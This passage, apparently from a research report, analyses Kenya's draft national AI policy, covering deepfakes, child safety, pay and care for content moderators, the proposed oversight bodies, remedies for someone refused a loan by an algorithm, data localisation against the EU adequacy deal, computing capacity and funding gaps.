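The exemption for personal use could also leave many political deepfakes outside the act. Someone working at home without pay could make a fake video of a politician, post it online, and argue that this was personal and non-commercial. The better reading is that publishing a deceptive video to thousands of people is not ordinary consumer use, but the act should make this explicit.

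The AI Bill, a separate proposal in the Senate, goes further and would punish some deepfakes with up to two years in prison and a fine of up to 5 million shillings. In *What Kenya's AI Bill Gets Wrong About Political Expression*, Orembo (2026) accepts that labelling rules are common worldwide but objects to the criminal offence. A labelling rule threatens political speech less, since a satirist can add a label and still publish. CIPESA wants the draft policy to do more about AI in elections and political advertising, and to recognise harassment that targets women.

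New legal duties are unlikely to take effect before the general election in August 2027. A government committee has recommended stronger checks on official communications to counter cloned voices and fake videos of officials, according to iAfrica's *Kenya Committee Proposes National Framework to Counter AI-Enabled Cyber Threats and Deepfakes* (2026). These checks could help even when scammers ignore labelling rules, because people would be able to confirm that a real message is authentic. But the committee's proposals are separate from the draft policy and have no timeline.

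### Children

The draft would protect children, people with disabilities and other vulnerable groups from harmful or manipulative AI. Issaias and Khaoma expect this to include statutory standards of care for organisations that develop or deploy AI. A company with a chatbot for teenagers might have to stop it from pressing lonely users to keep talking, or make sure it directs users in danger to an adult who can help.

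To apply special rules to children, a company has to know which users are children. Strict age checks could mean collecting identity documents or face scans from everyone, which would conflict with the draft's privacy aims. A company could collect less of this data by making its product safe for children by default and checking age only for features that need it.

MPs also raised AI-generated sexual abuse material, where existing law is much stronger. The Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act, 2018 makes it a crime to produce or distribute child sexual abuse material, including realistic images, so Kenya mainly needs investigators who can trace the people responsible.

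### Data workers and jobs

The draft's labour provisions are unusually specific and cover content moderators and data annotators, who label text, images and audio to train AI models. Kenya is a major centre for both kinds of work. Moderators there have earned between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour, compared with averages of $21 to $27 in the United States, according to Mwanaspoti's *AI giants face new minimum pay, mental healthcare rule in Kenya*. Workers on Meta and OpenAI projects at the outsourcing company Sama have complained of low pay, psychological trauma and exposure to images of murder and child abuse. Sama denies the allegations. In a study linked to KICTANet, the ministry's partner on the draft, 27% of surveyed moderators reported significant mental distress, according to ITWeb Africa.

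Under the draft, AI companies and outsourcing firms would have to protect these workers from harmful content as far as possible and give them access to mental health support. The government would publish guidelines on written contracts, working conditions and complaints. Any surveillance of workers would have to be proportionate. The framework would also cover the global companies that commission the work, which matters because outsourcing lets them distance themselves from the people who do it.

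According to the text Mwanaspoti quotes, the draft would have the government "support" fair pay standards and "promote" duty-of-care standards. This is weaker than setting a wage, so the headline's phrase "new minimum pay" is an overstatement. The draft also proposes pay benchmarks based on international rates for equivalent work, and companies would have to disclose how their pay compares. A company could apparently pay below the benchmark as long as it disclosed this. Techpoint Africa also overstates the draft by calling the duty-of-care standards "binding", since they would first need a law or regulations behind them.

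Employers could reasonably object that higher costs would send the work to India or the Philippines, where companies also find young people willing to accept low pay. But disclosure is a mild measure, and Kenyan pay is so far below American pay that there is room to raise it. Counselling and decent contracts would cost much less than matching American wages. CIPESA also supports fair labour standards for these workers.

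These provisions protect people who help to build AI, but many more could lose work to it. The Overseas Development Institute, a British think tank, estimated that about 2.5 million Kenyans have jobs that are highly or significantly exposed to automation by generative AI, Capital FM reports. Clerical and knowledge workers are among the most exposed. The researcher Alberto Lemma warned that the loss of entry-level office jobs could leave young people stuck between subsistence farming and "a hollowed-out formal sector".

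For this group, the ministry has offered MPs a study in which the Labour Ministry, the national statistics office, employers and workers would assess, sector by sector, how automation affects jobs, pay, working hours and recruitment. The results could help the government decide where to spend on training, but the study would give no new rights to a clerk whose employer replaced her with software.

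## Which bodies would oversee AI

The draft policy proposes a National AI and Emerging Technologies Council (the National Council) to coordinate the ministries and regulators that already deal with AI. The regulators would keep their own powers, and the draft does not propose a single AI regulator. Several regulators have already begun writing AI rules without waiting for the National Council. A person with a complaint about an AI system may therefore already have more than one body to go to, and the draft would not simplify the choice.

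### The National Council

CIPIT describes the plan as a hybrid model in which a few central bodies set the strategy and ministries, regulators, counties, companies and universities carry it out. The central bodies would be a steering committee, the National Council, a secretariat inside the ICT ministry and technical working groups. According to Khusoko, the Council would set the overall direction and an office would handle day-to-day coordination.

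It is unclear which body would rank highest. iAfrica calls the Council the top coordinating body, but Kambua describes the steering committee as the top decision-making level. They could both be right if the committee made the political decisions and the Council coordinated the work of ministries and regulators on them.

No list of the Council's members has been found, nor any rules for appointing or dismissing them. Ogada reports that the Council would coordinate ministries, regulators, academia and business, which could mean giving all four groups seats or only meeting with them regularly. The rules on dismissal would matter more than the number of seats, because a member whom the minister can remove at will is unlikely to criticise a system the ministry has just bought.

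Section 3.5.1 of the draft leaves the Council's establishment, powers and functions to the future act. Until Parliament passes that act, the Council could only coordinate, with no authority to fine a company, demand its records or take a system off the market. One of its few concrete tasks would be to keep the public registry of government AI systems, which Techpoint Africa says it would do jointly with the steering committee. The registry would depend on ministries sending in accurate entries.

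An act of Parliament could give the Council binding powers over companies, but much less power over other regulators, because the Constitution protects some public bodies from outside direction. Article 231 protects the Central Bank, Article 160 protects the courts, and Article 34 protects the body that sets media standards. Parliament could require these bodies to consult the Council or share information with it, but the Council could not tell the Central Bank how to supervise banks.

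The Council's reporting line is also undecided. CIPESA doubts that the Council would be independent, according to Kambua. It wants the Council to report directly to Parliament and to have explicit authority to audit systems, obtain information and enforce compliance. The plan for the secretariat gives good reason for that doubt, because the officials who prepare the Council's papers would work for a ministry that also promotes AI. But a secretariat in the ministry could start work quickly, and the act could move it out later.

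A new Kenya AI Safety Institute would do the technical work. Techpoint Africa reports that the institute would test models, compare their performance, deliberately attack them to find weaknesses and track incidents. This could help regulators with few specialists. For instance, a Central Bank official who suspected that a credit model was biased could ask the institute to test it. But the institute would be a technical centre, so a regulator would still have to act on its findings.

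### The Cabinet committee and the data council

The government already has one body for coordinating AI, the Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence. A Cabinet meeting chaired by President Ruto created it on 30 June 2026, three weeks before the ministry published the draft policy. Its job is to steer the National AI Strategy and coordinate policy across government, and Capital FM's *Govt Unveils AI Committee to Steer National Strategy* (2026) also mentions job creation and better public services.

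This overlaps with the Council's role, and no published document explains how the two would relate. The most natural arrangement would be for the Council to do the detailed work and the Cabinet committee to settle disagreements between ministries. CIPIT sees the committee as a place to resolve questions about mandates and resources across government. For example, if the health and ICT ministries both wanted to run the testing of diagnostic AI, a council without legal powers could only advise them, but the committee's ministers could decide which ministry would run it.

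The Council would have other advantages. It could include people from outside government, and once an act had created it, only Parliament could abolish it, whereas a president can dissolve a Cabinet committee at any time. But a ministry unhappy with the Council's advice might take its case to the committee, and the Council could soon lose influence.

The ICT ministry's draft National Data Governance Policy, dated May 2026, proposes a second council, this one for data, according to iAfrica. Gichana (2026) explains in *A Deep-Dive of the Draft Data Governance Policy, 2026* that the policy would go well beyond privacy to cover the use and economic value of data, particularly data that is not about identifiable people.

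Suppose a startup wants thousands of X-rays from public hospitals, with the names removed, to train a diagnostic model. The data council might set the terms for sharing them, the National Council would want to know what the model is for, and the ODPC would want to know whether anyone could still identify the patients. These are all reasonable concerns, but the startup might have to explain the same project to all three bodies.

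It is odd that one ministry has proposed both councils, especially since, as CIPIT notes, its data policy cautions against fragmented, standalone laws. Neither council has a statute yet, so merging them would be easy now but much harder once each has members and a budget. One council with a committee on data would probably be enough.

### Regulators that are already writing rules

Five sets of rules or proposals are already in circulation, and they differ a lot in legal weight.

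| Body | Legal basis | What it asks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODPC | Data Protection Act, 2019, and its 2021 regulations | Risk assessments, notices, explanations and human review when AI uses personal data | Draft guidance, July 2026 |
| Central Bank | Central Bank of Kenya Act and Banking Act | Banks consider whether they can explain their AI's results and whether it is biased | Draft guidelines; comments closed on 7 November 2026 |
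| Media Council | Media Council Act, 2013 | Outlets disclose AI-assisted editorial content | Already applies |
| Judiciary | Its constitutional independence and control of its own administration | Rules for the courts' own use of AI | Draft policy |
| Committee on AI and cybersecurity, under the ICT ministry | None of its own | Risk assessments, security audits and checks on official messages | Recommendations with no timeline |

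The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC) has the most detailed draft. Its *Guidance Note on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats AI in credit scoring, recruitment, health diagnosis and several other fields as high-risk. Organisations would have to assess the effects on people's data before launch, provide meaningful human review and audit the system regularly. They would also have to register with the ODPC, as many already must under existing regulations.

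A guidance note cannot create new duties, but it shows how the regulator interprets the Act, and two of the interpretations in this one favour the public. First, the note defines an automated decision as one "without any meaningful human involvement". Under that definition, a lender could not avoid section 35 by adding a token human approval. The note's checklist goes further and calls for human review wherever AI "significantly contributes" to a decision. Second, the note counts scores and predictions about a person as personal data, so a customer could ask to see her own credit score.

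If the ODPC keeps these passages, some of what the draft policy promises will be available before the policy takes effect. A company could still challenge the passages in court, arguing that a guidance note cannot widen section 35. The company would have a better case against the checklist than against the definition, because a machine that only contributes to a decision has not made it alone.

The ODPC has also begun to cover the draft policy's wider subject matter, with a companion note on emerging technologies that was open for comment from 1 to 17 August, according to Digital Policy Alert. In its AI note, the ODPC tells companies to follow their sector regulators' rules as well, but does not say whose rules prevail in a conflict. CIPESA has asked for clarity on a likely overlap between the ODPC's own register and the register of high-risk models that the AI Bill would create.

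The Central Bank's guidelines are less clear because reports describe them differently. The bank opened them for comment on 10 September as part of a large revision of its banking rules, and KDRTV's *CBK Proposes New Powers to Rein In Kenya’s Biggest Banks* (2026) concentrates on limits to the growth of the largest banks. On AI, iAfrica describes matters that banks should consider. The Standard's headline, *Banks must seek approval before using AI to reject or approve loans*, gives a much stricter rule. Ngugi's headline for the same report, *CBK warns banks against use of AI to reject or approve loans*, suggests that the Central Bank would prefer banks not to use AI for these decisions at all.

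If banks only had to "consider" bias, one could do so in an internal memo and launch a product the next day. A requirement for approval would let the Central Bank stop the product before any customer used it. Requiring approval would also affect a great deal of lending. The Standard reports that one large bank uses machine-learning models to approve mobile loans worth 1.5 billion shillings a day.

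In a Central Bank survey, 93% of financial institutions wanted formal guidance on AI, according to Business Today. Half were already using AI, and about 65% of those used it to score credit risk, but few had ways to detect bias, explain the results or offer customers redress, iAfrica reports.

The Media Council and the Judiciary have narrower roles. The Media Council's rule helps readers find out whether AI was used to help write an article, but it does not cover people who post fake videos from private accounts. The Judiciary's policy would apply to the courts' own use of AI and would not regulate the companies that appear before them.

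The proposal on AI and cybersecurity would add another reporting line. A multi-agency committee chaired by Principal Secretary Tanui has recommended an Integrated National AI-Cyber Resilience Framework. The committee wants tighter security when government agencies adopt AI, better sharing of information about threats, and a review of the law to clarify who is accountable. An inter-agency group would track progress and report to the National Security Council Committee, according to iAfrica. If criminals broke into a government AI system, security agencies would want to keep the details secret while they investigated, but the ODPC might need to tell the people whose data was stolen. It would help if the National Council decided in advance who announces what.

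### A refused loan

In KBC's *AI already decides who gets a loan in Kenya* (2026), Kevin Mutiso, who chairs an industry association, writes that Kenya's 256 licensed digital lenders have made 8.37 million loans worth more than 150 billion shillings. The average loan is about 18,000 shillings. Suppose Wanjiru, a trader in Nakuru, applies for that amount through an app to buy goods to sell. A model scores her mobile-money history, and the app rejects her application within seconds.

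Wanjiru should start with the lender, because only the lender can change the decision quickly. Under section 35 she can ask it to reconsider. The ODPC's draft guidance would have the lender tell her that the decision was automated, explain the main factors and give the case to a person with authority to reverse the result. If the model used a wrong record, such as a loan she has already repaid, she can have the record corrected. But she has no right to the loan, and the reviewer may refuse her again for good reasons.

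If the lender ignores her, she can complain to the data regulator, the ODPC. The guidance lists several grounds that would fit her case, including the lack of a human review, a refusal to explain the decision and discriminatory profiling. The ODPC can investigate, order the lender to change its practice and fine it.

It is less certain that the ODPC can get her any money. In 2026 Justice Francis Andayi of the High Court set aside an order for a Nairobi healthcare business to pay 1.25 million shillings in compensation, Kenyan Digest reports. He reasoned that the Data Protection Act lets the commissioner impose penalties and order corrections but does not expressly give the commissioner power to decide compensation. That power appears in regulation 14(3)(e), which may go further than Parliament allowed. He also thought it unfair for the commissioner to investigate, prosecute and decide the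 same case.

Justice Andayi left the regulation in place and said it should be tested in a separate case in which the Attorney-General could take part. Earlier awards also stand, including the 900,000 shillings that the ODPC ordered the lender Platinum Credit to pay one man. Section 65 of the Act still entitles people to compensation for damage, so the doubt is about who may award it. That doubt is a serious problem for Wanjiru, because if only a court can award compensation, few borrowers will hire a lawyer over an 18,000-shilling loan, and lenders will have less to fear from treating them badly.

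The Central Bank of Kenya has had regulations for digital lenders since 2022 and has drafted new ones for lenders that do not take deposits. Borrowers can therefore complain to the Central Bank about how a licensed lender behaves. Its AI guidelines form part of the rules for banks, so they would probably not help someone refused a loan by an app without a banking licence, while someone refused by a bank's app could have more protection.

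The borrower could also argue in court that the model discriminated against her, since Article 27 of the Constitution guarantees equality. A lawsuit would be slow and expensive, and would make more sense for a group of borrowers with the same complaint.

The draft policy would not give Wanjiru a new place to complain, at least at first. According to Issaias and Khaoma (2026), the framework's planned mechanisms for complaints, appeals and redress would need later legislation. The National Council would not hear her case. The AI Safety Institute might test the lender's model, but only a regulator could order changes. The public registry would not help her because it covers government systems. Her best hope from the draft is that the future act would extend her right to an explanation and a review to decisions made only partly by a machine.

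### Where the answers could conflict

Wanjiru's lender could also receive conflicting instructions, most clearly about data. The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner gives the example of a lender that commits a breach by collecting contact lists and social media activity it does not need to judge whether someone is creditworthy. But a draft consumer protection framework of March 2026, which the Central Bank and two other regulators support, would make lenders prove that borrowers can repay, according to TechCabal's *Kenya wants lenders to prove borrowers can repay before approving loans*.

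A lender can satisfy both regulators when a customer has a salary and a long record of payments. Wanjiru has no payslip and only a few months of mobile-money records. The lender might want more information to show that she can repay, but the ODPC might object to the lender collecting it. A lender that wants to avoid trouble with either regulator will refuse her. The ODPC's guidance is not entirely consistent on this, because a later case study describes, without objection, a lender that scores people on "social metadata".

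The regulators could also classify the same system differently. The ODPC's draft counts all AI credit scoring as high-risk. Mutiso wants that label only for opaque systems that work on their own, and would exempt a simple scorecard that a supervisor can understand. He has a point, since a lender can explain a scorecard with three variables to any customer. But a simple scorecard can still discriminate, for example by marking down everyone from a poor neighbourhood, so it should still be checked for bias. If the Central Bank adopted Mutiso's approach, a lender could face light rules from the Central Bank and the full set from the ODPC for the same system.

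A third problem is that one regulator could approve a model that another later objects to. If the Central Bank approved a bank's model and the ODPC later found it unfair to women, the bank would complain that it had followed the rules. Both regulators might have done their jobs properly, because the Central Bank is mainly concerned with the safety of the banking system and the ODPC with how organisations use personal data. At the moment the two could negotiate, but if they failed to agree, only a court could settle the matter. The National Council could usefully bring them together to write a joint rule, but it could not impose one.

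### One regulator or several

The AI Bill would deal with this by creating a central AI Commissioner. The Standard's *Inside Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill and the fight for accountability* argues that such an office could provide consistent oversight and a clear avenue for complaints. Wanjiru could complain without knowing which law the lender had broken. A job applicant rejected by recruitment software would benefit even more, because recruitment has no regulator equivalent to the Central Bank. A central office could also bring scarce experts together, and it would detect patterns that a single-sector regulator would miss, such as a bank and an insurance company using the same faulty model.

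Some supporters also want oversight to start early. Under the AI Bill, nobody could develop or use a high-risk system without approval, and TechCabal's *Kenya moves to criminalise unapproved “high-risk” AI deployment* (2026) lists credit scoring among the likely targets. Mike Olukoye, a technology lawyer, told TechCabal that early oversight could limit harm before it spreads. Like advance checks on biometric systems, the approval requirement would cause delays, especially for a startup that changes its model every week.

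The best argument for several regulators is that most AI harm is specific to a field. The Central Bank understands the effects of borrowing too much, and a health regulator the danger of a missed diagnosis. Both already have staff, inspectors and legal powers. Vellum's *Examining Kenya’s Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges* makes this case and warns that duplicated oversight could reduce efficiency. Mutiso would make the Central Bank the lead AI regulator in finance, so that no lender "answers to five agencies for one model". Lenders prefer a regulator they know, but Mutiso also asks for duties that would cost them money, including clear reasons for every automated refusal and human review on request.

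Kenya already divides financial regulation in this way. Chambers' *Fintech 2026* finds that the division allows for specialised oversight but causes overlap and ambiguity, and suggests a single framework for traditional and digital finance. If regulators have not fully solved this problem in finance, they may struggle to solve it for AI across the whole economy.

Rwanda has chosen a more centralized body. Its Cabinet approved a National Artificial Intelligence Agency on 8 June 2026, three years after the country adopted its AI policy, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The agency's mandate covers AI development, adoption, investment and governance. Companies will know which agency to approach, but an agency that has to attract investors may hesitate to punish them. Kenya's Council would face a milder version of this conflict because its secretariat would sit in the ICT ministry, but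 the ODPC and the Central Bank could still act without the Council's consent.

On balance, coordination is the better starting point for Kenya. A new commissioner would not replace the ODPC or the Central Bank unless Parliament took powers away from them, and the Constitution would make that difficult in the Central Bank's case. Without such changes, Wanjiru would have one more office on her list. Daniel Omwoyo, the IT expert, told Capital FM that businesses would want to know how a new body would work with the ODPC. They would also want coordinated regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products under supervision, instead of several separate approvals.

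But coordination will not work if the Council can only hold meetings. The future act should let it name a lead regulator for each sector to receive complaints about AI and refer them where necessary. The act should also set a deadline for regulators to publish a joint position when their rules conflict. None of this would require the Council to direct the Central Bank. The act should also make one body responsible for fields that have no regulator of their own, such as recruitment, where a rejected applicant could otherwise complain only about the use of her data.

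## Data storage, computing capacity and funding

The draft policy would have Kenya keep its most sensitive public data in the country and build more of the computing capacity needed to use it. The storage rule could clash with a data agreement that Kenya has almost finished negotiating with the European Union, though careful wording would avoid most of the conflict. The computing plans would be expensive, and the government has not set money aside for them.

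### What would have to stay in Kenya

The draft has a separate pillar on sovereignty because, as Issaias and Khaoma explain, Kenyan AI depends heavily on foreign platforms, cloud services and models. "Sensitive/strategic" datasets would have to be stored or processed in Kenya (data localisation), and the state would control transfers abroad. The government would also sort computer systems into tiers. Critical systems would have to run in Kenya on a sovereign cloud, which is under the state's own law and control, while lower-risk ones could use a commercial cloud or a mixture.

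Ogada mentions another rule, which would require AI platform providers to ensure that Kenyan law governs data generated in Kenya. This would not necessarily mean storing the data there, since the Data Protection Act can already apply to Kenyans' records on a server in Ireland.

No list of the datasets or definition of "strategic" or "critical" has been found, but existing rules give some idea of what the terms might cover. Regulations from 2021 under the Data Protection Act require organisations that process personal data for certain public purposes to keep at least a working copy in a data centre in Kenya. Those purposes include elections, civil registration, basic education and health care. Kenya's 2025 Cloud Policy sorts public bodies' data into three categories, according to Afriwise's *Establishing the Regional Digital Hub*. Top secret data must stay in a dedicated government cloud in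 Kenya. Restricted data must also go to government cloud providers, but can be stored in a public cloud.

It is also unclear who would classify the data. The government body that holds a dataset knows it best, but its officials would get into trouble for a leak and not for excessive caution, so they would probably label too much as strategic. It would be sensible for the holder to classify the data using common criteria, and for a second body, perhaps the data council that the ministry has proposed separately, to hear objections.

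The known exceptions for "controlled" transfers must mean that some sensitive data could leave Kenya with permission, but the published summaries contain no details about who would give it or on what grounds.

### The X-ray collection

The Ministry of Health already uses AI to detect tuberculosis in chest X-rays. It could, for example, gather 200,000 of these X-rays from public hospitals, along with each patient's diagnosis, so that Kenyan researchers can train a better model.

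While the names are attached, the collection is sensitive personal data, and the 2021 regulations probably already require at least one copy to be kept in Kenya. It would more likely count as restricted than top secret under the Cloud Policy. The draft policy would therefore change little at this stage, except that the ministry might no longer be able to keep a second copy abroad.

The position is less clear for properly anonymised X-rays, which are no longer personal data but could still be strategic. According to the Atlantic Council's *Kenya wants to monetize its data*, the separate draft data governance policy treats anonymised data as a strategic national asset and proposes a marketplace for it. Kenyan courts have already blocked an arrangement that tied American aid to the sharing of anonymised health data. The ICT ministry could end up with one policy that keeps the X-rays in Kenya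 and another that promotes their sale. The two could work together if buyers paid to use the images on a Kenyan server without receiving copies.

Next, the researchers need powerful computers. If they can't find enough affordable capacity in Nairobi, they will want to rent it from a foreign cloud company. The storage rule might forbid this because the data is sensitive, while the rule on systems might allow it because a training run is not critical. The case for local hosting is stronger for the system that reads a clinic's daily X-rays, because the clinic can wait a week for a better model but can't go a week without that system. The government would need to decide which rule prevails when the two conflict.

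Finally, a university in Berlin asks for the images. The ministry could apply for permission to send them, or let the university's researchers log in to a server in Nairobi, analyse the images there and take away only the results. The second option would usually be better, since both sides get the research and the images stay in Kenya. Data protection lawyers may still count remote access as a transfer, so the future rules should settle whether it is one. They should also cover the trained model, because the draft's sovereignty pillar extends to models built on Kenyan data.

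### The agreement with the EU

The EU restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside it. An adequacy decision removes most of the paperwork for transfers to a country that protects data about as well as the EU does. In *Opening remarks* in May 2024, Šimek, the EU's deputy ambassador, called it the most comprehensive legal mechanism for free and safe data flows and announced the start of adequacy talks with Kenya, the first in Africa.

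Kenya and the EU announced on 16 November 2026 that they had concluded technical negotiations on a data adequacy deal, according to Capital FM's *Kenya, EU conclude talks on landmark data adequacy deal*. Each side would recognise the other's data protections. Capital FM expects the main benefits to go to outsourcing, financial services, research and digital technology. For instance, a Nairobi call centre could handle a German insurer's customer records without special contract clauses for the transfer.

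None of this is in force yet, because both sides still have to adopt formal decisions. For Brazil, the EU's procedure took from September 2025 to January 2026 (Kanstinger, 2026, *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards*). At the same pace, a procedure that began this December would end in about April 2027. But the Kenyan talks have overrun before. Immaculate Kassait, the outgoing data commissioner, had hoped for a decision by mid-2025, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *EU Commission and Kenya close to agreeing a mutual adequacy agreement*.

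Adequacy is in tension with localisation because it lets personal data cross the border, while localisation keeps it in the country. How serious the problem is depends on whose data is involved. The insurer's records are not Kenyan public data, so the storage rule would not affect them. The wording Ogada reports could affect them, though, because the call centre's notes on each conversation are arguably "data generated in Kenya". The government should exempt data that foreign customers send to Kenya for processing, or it could weaken the industry that stands to gain most.

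The X-rays are a harder case. If they still identify patients, an adequacy arrangement would let the ministry send them to Berlin without extra safeguards, but the reported terms would not require it to. A government can keep its own records in the country, much as a bank can. A rule barring private hospitals from sending similar records to Europe would be more difficult to defend, because it would restrict transfers the arrangement was meant to make easier.

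According to Mondaq's *A New Era For Personal Data Transfers*, Brazil's side of the data-transfer deal excludes transfers made exclusively for public security, defence, state security or criminal investigation, but covers other personal data, including sensitive data. Kenya could use this as a precedent for police and military databases, but a general ban on exporting health data would go much further than Brazil's exclusions.

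Kenya can reconcile the two plans by requiring local storage for named public datasets and letting private companies use European servers, apart from a few exceptions in law. The EU does not seem to oppose local hosting as such. Officials discussed sovereign data centres and cloud infrastructure in Brussels on 23 and 24 November, according to the European Commission's *EU and Kenya hold successful digital dialogue*.

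The EU may care less about where the servers are than about who can access the data on them. Under EU data protection law, the Commission must consider how far a country's authorities can access personal data, and it must review an adequacy decision at least every four years. A state-run cloud that security agencies could search without proper legal limits would put the decision at risk even if Kenya dropped localisation. Kenya would be wise to publish the storage criteria and the limits on access before the EU decides, so that Kenyan companies don't build a business on an arrangement that might not last.

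### Control against cost

Supporters of localisation mostly argue that Kenya needs more control over its data. Asked whether the country had enough control over data held by foreign companies, Kassait answered "yes and no", according to allAfrica's *Kassait Warns Kenya Is Playing Catch-Up As Foreign Firms Control Digital Infrastructure* (2026). She said Kenya had policies, including one on cloud computing, but that its dependence on outside technology and limited technical capacity weakened it in negotiations with global firms. Brookings' *AI sovereignty in Kenya* describes foreign control of Kenyans' data, and of the revenue from it, as a form of "digital colonization".

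Local companies have a commercial interest too. Atlancis, EverseTech and iXAfrica launched Servernah Cloud in Nairobi this year, which The Standard's *Tech firms launch country first sovereign cloud to protect sensitive data* describes as the country's first sovereign-hosted cloud and AI platform. Michael Michie, who runs EverseTech, wants "managed interdependence", in which Kenya works with foreign partners but controls sensitive data and critical systems locally. His company would profit from a localisation rule, but his position is moderate and close to the draft's tiers. Steady government business could help such firms grow, but it could also let them charge more if ministries had no alternative providers.

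Storing data in Kenya would address only some security concerns. A Kenyan court can more easily enforce an order over a server in Nairobi, and a foreign government would find it harder to cut the server off. But American law can require American companies to hand over data they control abroad, including data held in Nairobi. Local storage also does not stop hackers. The chair of the National Assembly committee that questioned the ministry in November cited a reported breach at the Business Registration Service, a Kenyan state body.

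Cost is the main objection to localisation. HapaKenya's *Kenya’s Draft National Data Governance Policy needs retooling to make it useful* (2026) points out that most Kenyan startups rely on Amazon, Microsoft and Google for cheap capacity and advanced AI tools. Moving them too early to a young local cloud could raise their costs and drive investors away. The Association for Competitive Technology, a trade group for app developers, argues that trusted data flows would bring the economic value the government wants without localisation. Both were writing about the data governance draft, but their points apply equally to the AI policy.

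EUISS, the EU's security research institute, regards local storage as crucial to African digital sovereignty but warns that overly strict rules could split the continent's markets. A Kenyan health startup would struggle to expand to Uganda and Tanzania if each country required it to use local servers. In its response to the data regulator's draft note on emerging technologies, CIPESA argues that data localisation should apply only where a specific statute requires it. It fears that the note's restrictions on systems tied to "the strategic interests of the state" could become localisation in practice.

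CIPESA's limit would also suit the draft policy. Tiers address much of the objection about cost, but only while the top tier stays small, and officials could easily enlarge it under a vague term like "strategic". If Parliament had to approve each category, a ministry would at least need to explain why a dataset could not safely leave the country.

### Computers, connections and skills

Kenya's limited domestic computing power makes localisation much more burdensome. Khusoko lists patchy access to affordable computing, skills shortages and fragmented data systems among the gaps described in the draft.

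The draft's main response is a National AI Compute Access Programme, which Techpoint Africa describes as a way for researchers, startups and public institutions to use computers they could not afford alone. The draft also proposes tax relief on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculations in modern AI. Kenya would ask the East African Community, its regional trade bloc, to classify GPUs as educational equipment. Members share a common external tariff, so Kenya would need the other members' agreement to change the import duty.

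Kenya has an advantage in energy because it gets much of its electricity from underground heat. The ministry hopes to run data centres on this geothermal power. These centres would produce less carbon than those running on coal or gas, but cooling the machines can take a lot of water. According to Kambua, CIPESA wants companies' environmental figures independently checked and the results published in the public registry.

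Servernah Cloud is already open to customers, but the launch report gives neither its capacity nor its prices. At a forum in Nairobi in February, Kenya and Italy also granted computing access to 130 innovators from across Africa, according to The Standard's *Kenya, Italy hand 130 African startups keys to AI revolution*. This access helps the recipients but is not a national service.

How much more computing capacity Kenya needs depends on what it wants to build. A university can train a model to read X-rays on a few good GPUs, but a large language model that competes with the best American or Chinese ones would take many thousands, and Kenya would be unwise to try to build one. The draft's National African Languages and Voice AI Programme could need an amount in between. It would create shared collections of text and speech in Kiswahili and other Kenyan languages, which developers could use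 to adapt existing models at far lower cost than training new ones.

Better internet connections would help even people who never train an AI model. European partners plan to bring fibre to 3,000 schools, health centres and digital hubs. Kenyan authorities estimate that expanding fibre networks, building data centres and strengthening software capacity would cost about $5 billion, according to Shore Africa's *Kenya leads Africa with first formal digital talks with EU*.

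The draft also calls for local people who can install, maintain and repair the equipment. The government is already expanding digital hubs and its Jitume training centres, but training for online work does not prepare someone to run a GPU cluster. CIPESA raises the problem of keeping people with these skills. A ministry that trains a specialist may soon lose her to a bank or to a foreign employer that pays several times as much. Ogada also reports planned funding for AI innovation at universities and startups.

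### Who would pay

The National AI Strategy would cost an estimated 152 billion shillings over five years (roughly $1.18 billion by The Standard's conversion), or about 30 billion shillings a year. The Standard reported that in late November the ministry told MPs the 2026/27 budget has no specific funding for AI development, regulation or implementation, and that the ministry planned to approach the Treasury and development partners.

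Some AI spending falls under other budget headings. The tax authority runs its chatbot and the health ministry runs its X-ray system without a national AI budget. But this spending is hard to add up, and a hospital project does not pay for a shared computing centre.

The delay also raises the yearly cost. The financial year starts in July, so unless the Treasury provides money in a supplementary budget, the first dedicated funds might not arrive until July 2027. If most of the 152 billion shillings were still unspent by then, the government would need to spend about 43 billion a year to finish by the end of 2030. It is more likely to cut or extend the programme.

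No separate costing of the draft policy appears to be public. Khusoko mentions "new funding mechanisms" but gives no amounts. The strategy's figure is only a rough guide, because the draft adds bodies such as the National Council and the AI Safety Institute, while many of its infrastructure plans probably overlap with the strategy's. Adding the full cost of both documents together would therefore count some data centres twice. The ministry should publish a costing before Cabinet decides, not least because the High Court expected the government to disclose the cost of new state departments in November.

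Lack of money need not stop everything. Several of the proposals mainly need officials' time.

| Proposal | Main cost | Could it start without an AI budget? |
|---|---|---|
| Classify public datasets | Staff time | Yes |
| Register government AI systems | Staff time and a website | Yes |
| Put AI conditions in government contracts | Staff time and perhaps higher prices | Yes |
| Tax relief on GPUs | Lost tax revenue | Yes, if the other EAC members agree |
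| Compute Access Programme | Equipment or rented capacity, power and support staff | Only as a small pilot |
| AI Safety Institute | Specialists' salaries and testing equipment | Only on a small scale, perhaps within a university |
| Sovereign cloud and new data centres | Buildings, equipment and power | No, unless private investors pay |

The cheap measures are also a good place to begin because they would help the government work out what the expensive ones need to provide. Until ministries have classified their data and listed their AI systems, the government can only guess how much sovereign cloud to buy. The localisation rule should likewise wait until there is enough local capacity. If it took effect sooner, ministries would have to choose between overpaying and ignoring it.

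### Help from outside

Foreign partners are the obvious source of money, and Britain already paid for the drafting. The EU has announced 102 million euros of digital investment in Kenya, or about 15.3 billion shillings according to w.media's *EU commits investment worth US$ 116.7 million into digital infrastructure in Kenya*. This is a tenth of the strategy's cost, but it is for digital development in general. In November the EU and Kenya also agreed to explore an open-access computing facility for Kenyan startups, small businesses and research institutes. The facility would meet one of the draft's main aims, but iAfrica's *EU and Kenya Agree AI Cooperation and Close Data Adequacy Talks* notes that it has no funding or timetable yet.

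The United Arab Emirates has promised $1 billion for AI projects across Africa, but no share for Kenya has been reported. Michie thinks the money would do the most good if spent on computing, cloud capacity and public services. He says Kenya should insist on local capability, local control where necessary and benefits for the local economy. These conditions are reasonable, but they are harder to obtain for a government with no budget of its own for such projects.

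Kenya also signed a joint declaration with the American AI company Anthropic in New York on 22 September 2026. It covers skills, research, AI safety, and the use of AI in public services, education and health, according to Capital FM's *Kenya, Anthropic sign framework for responsible AI cooperation* (2026). Ministries and agencies can develop their own programmes under it, but it sets out no specific projects. The prime cabinet secretary's office and the foreign ministry guide the cooperation, so the ICT ministry will need to make sure any projects fit its policy.

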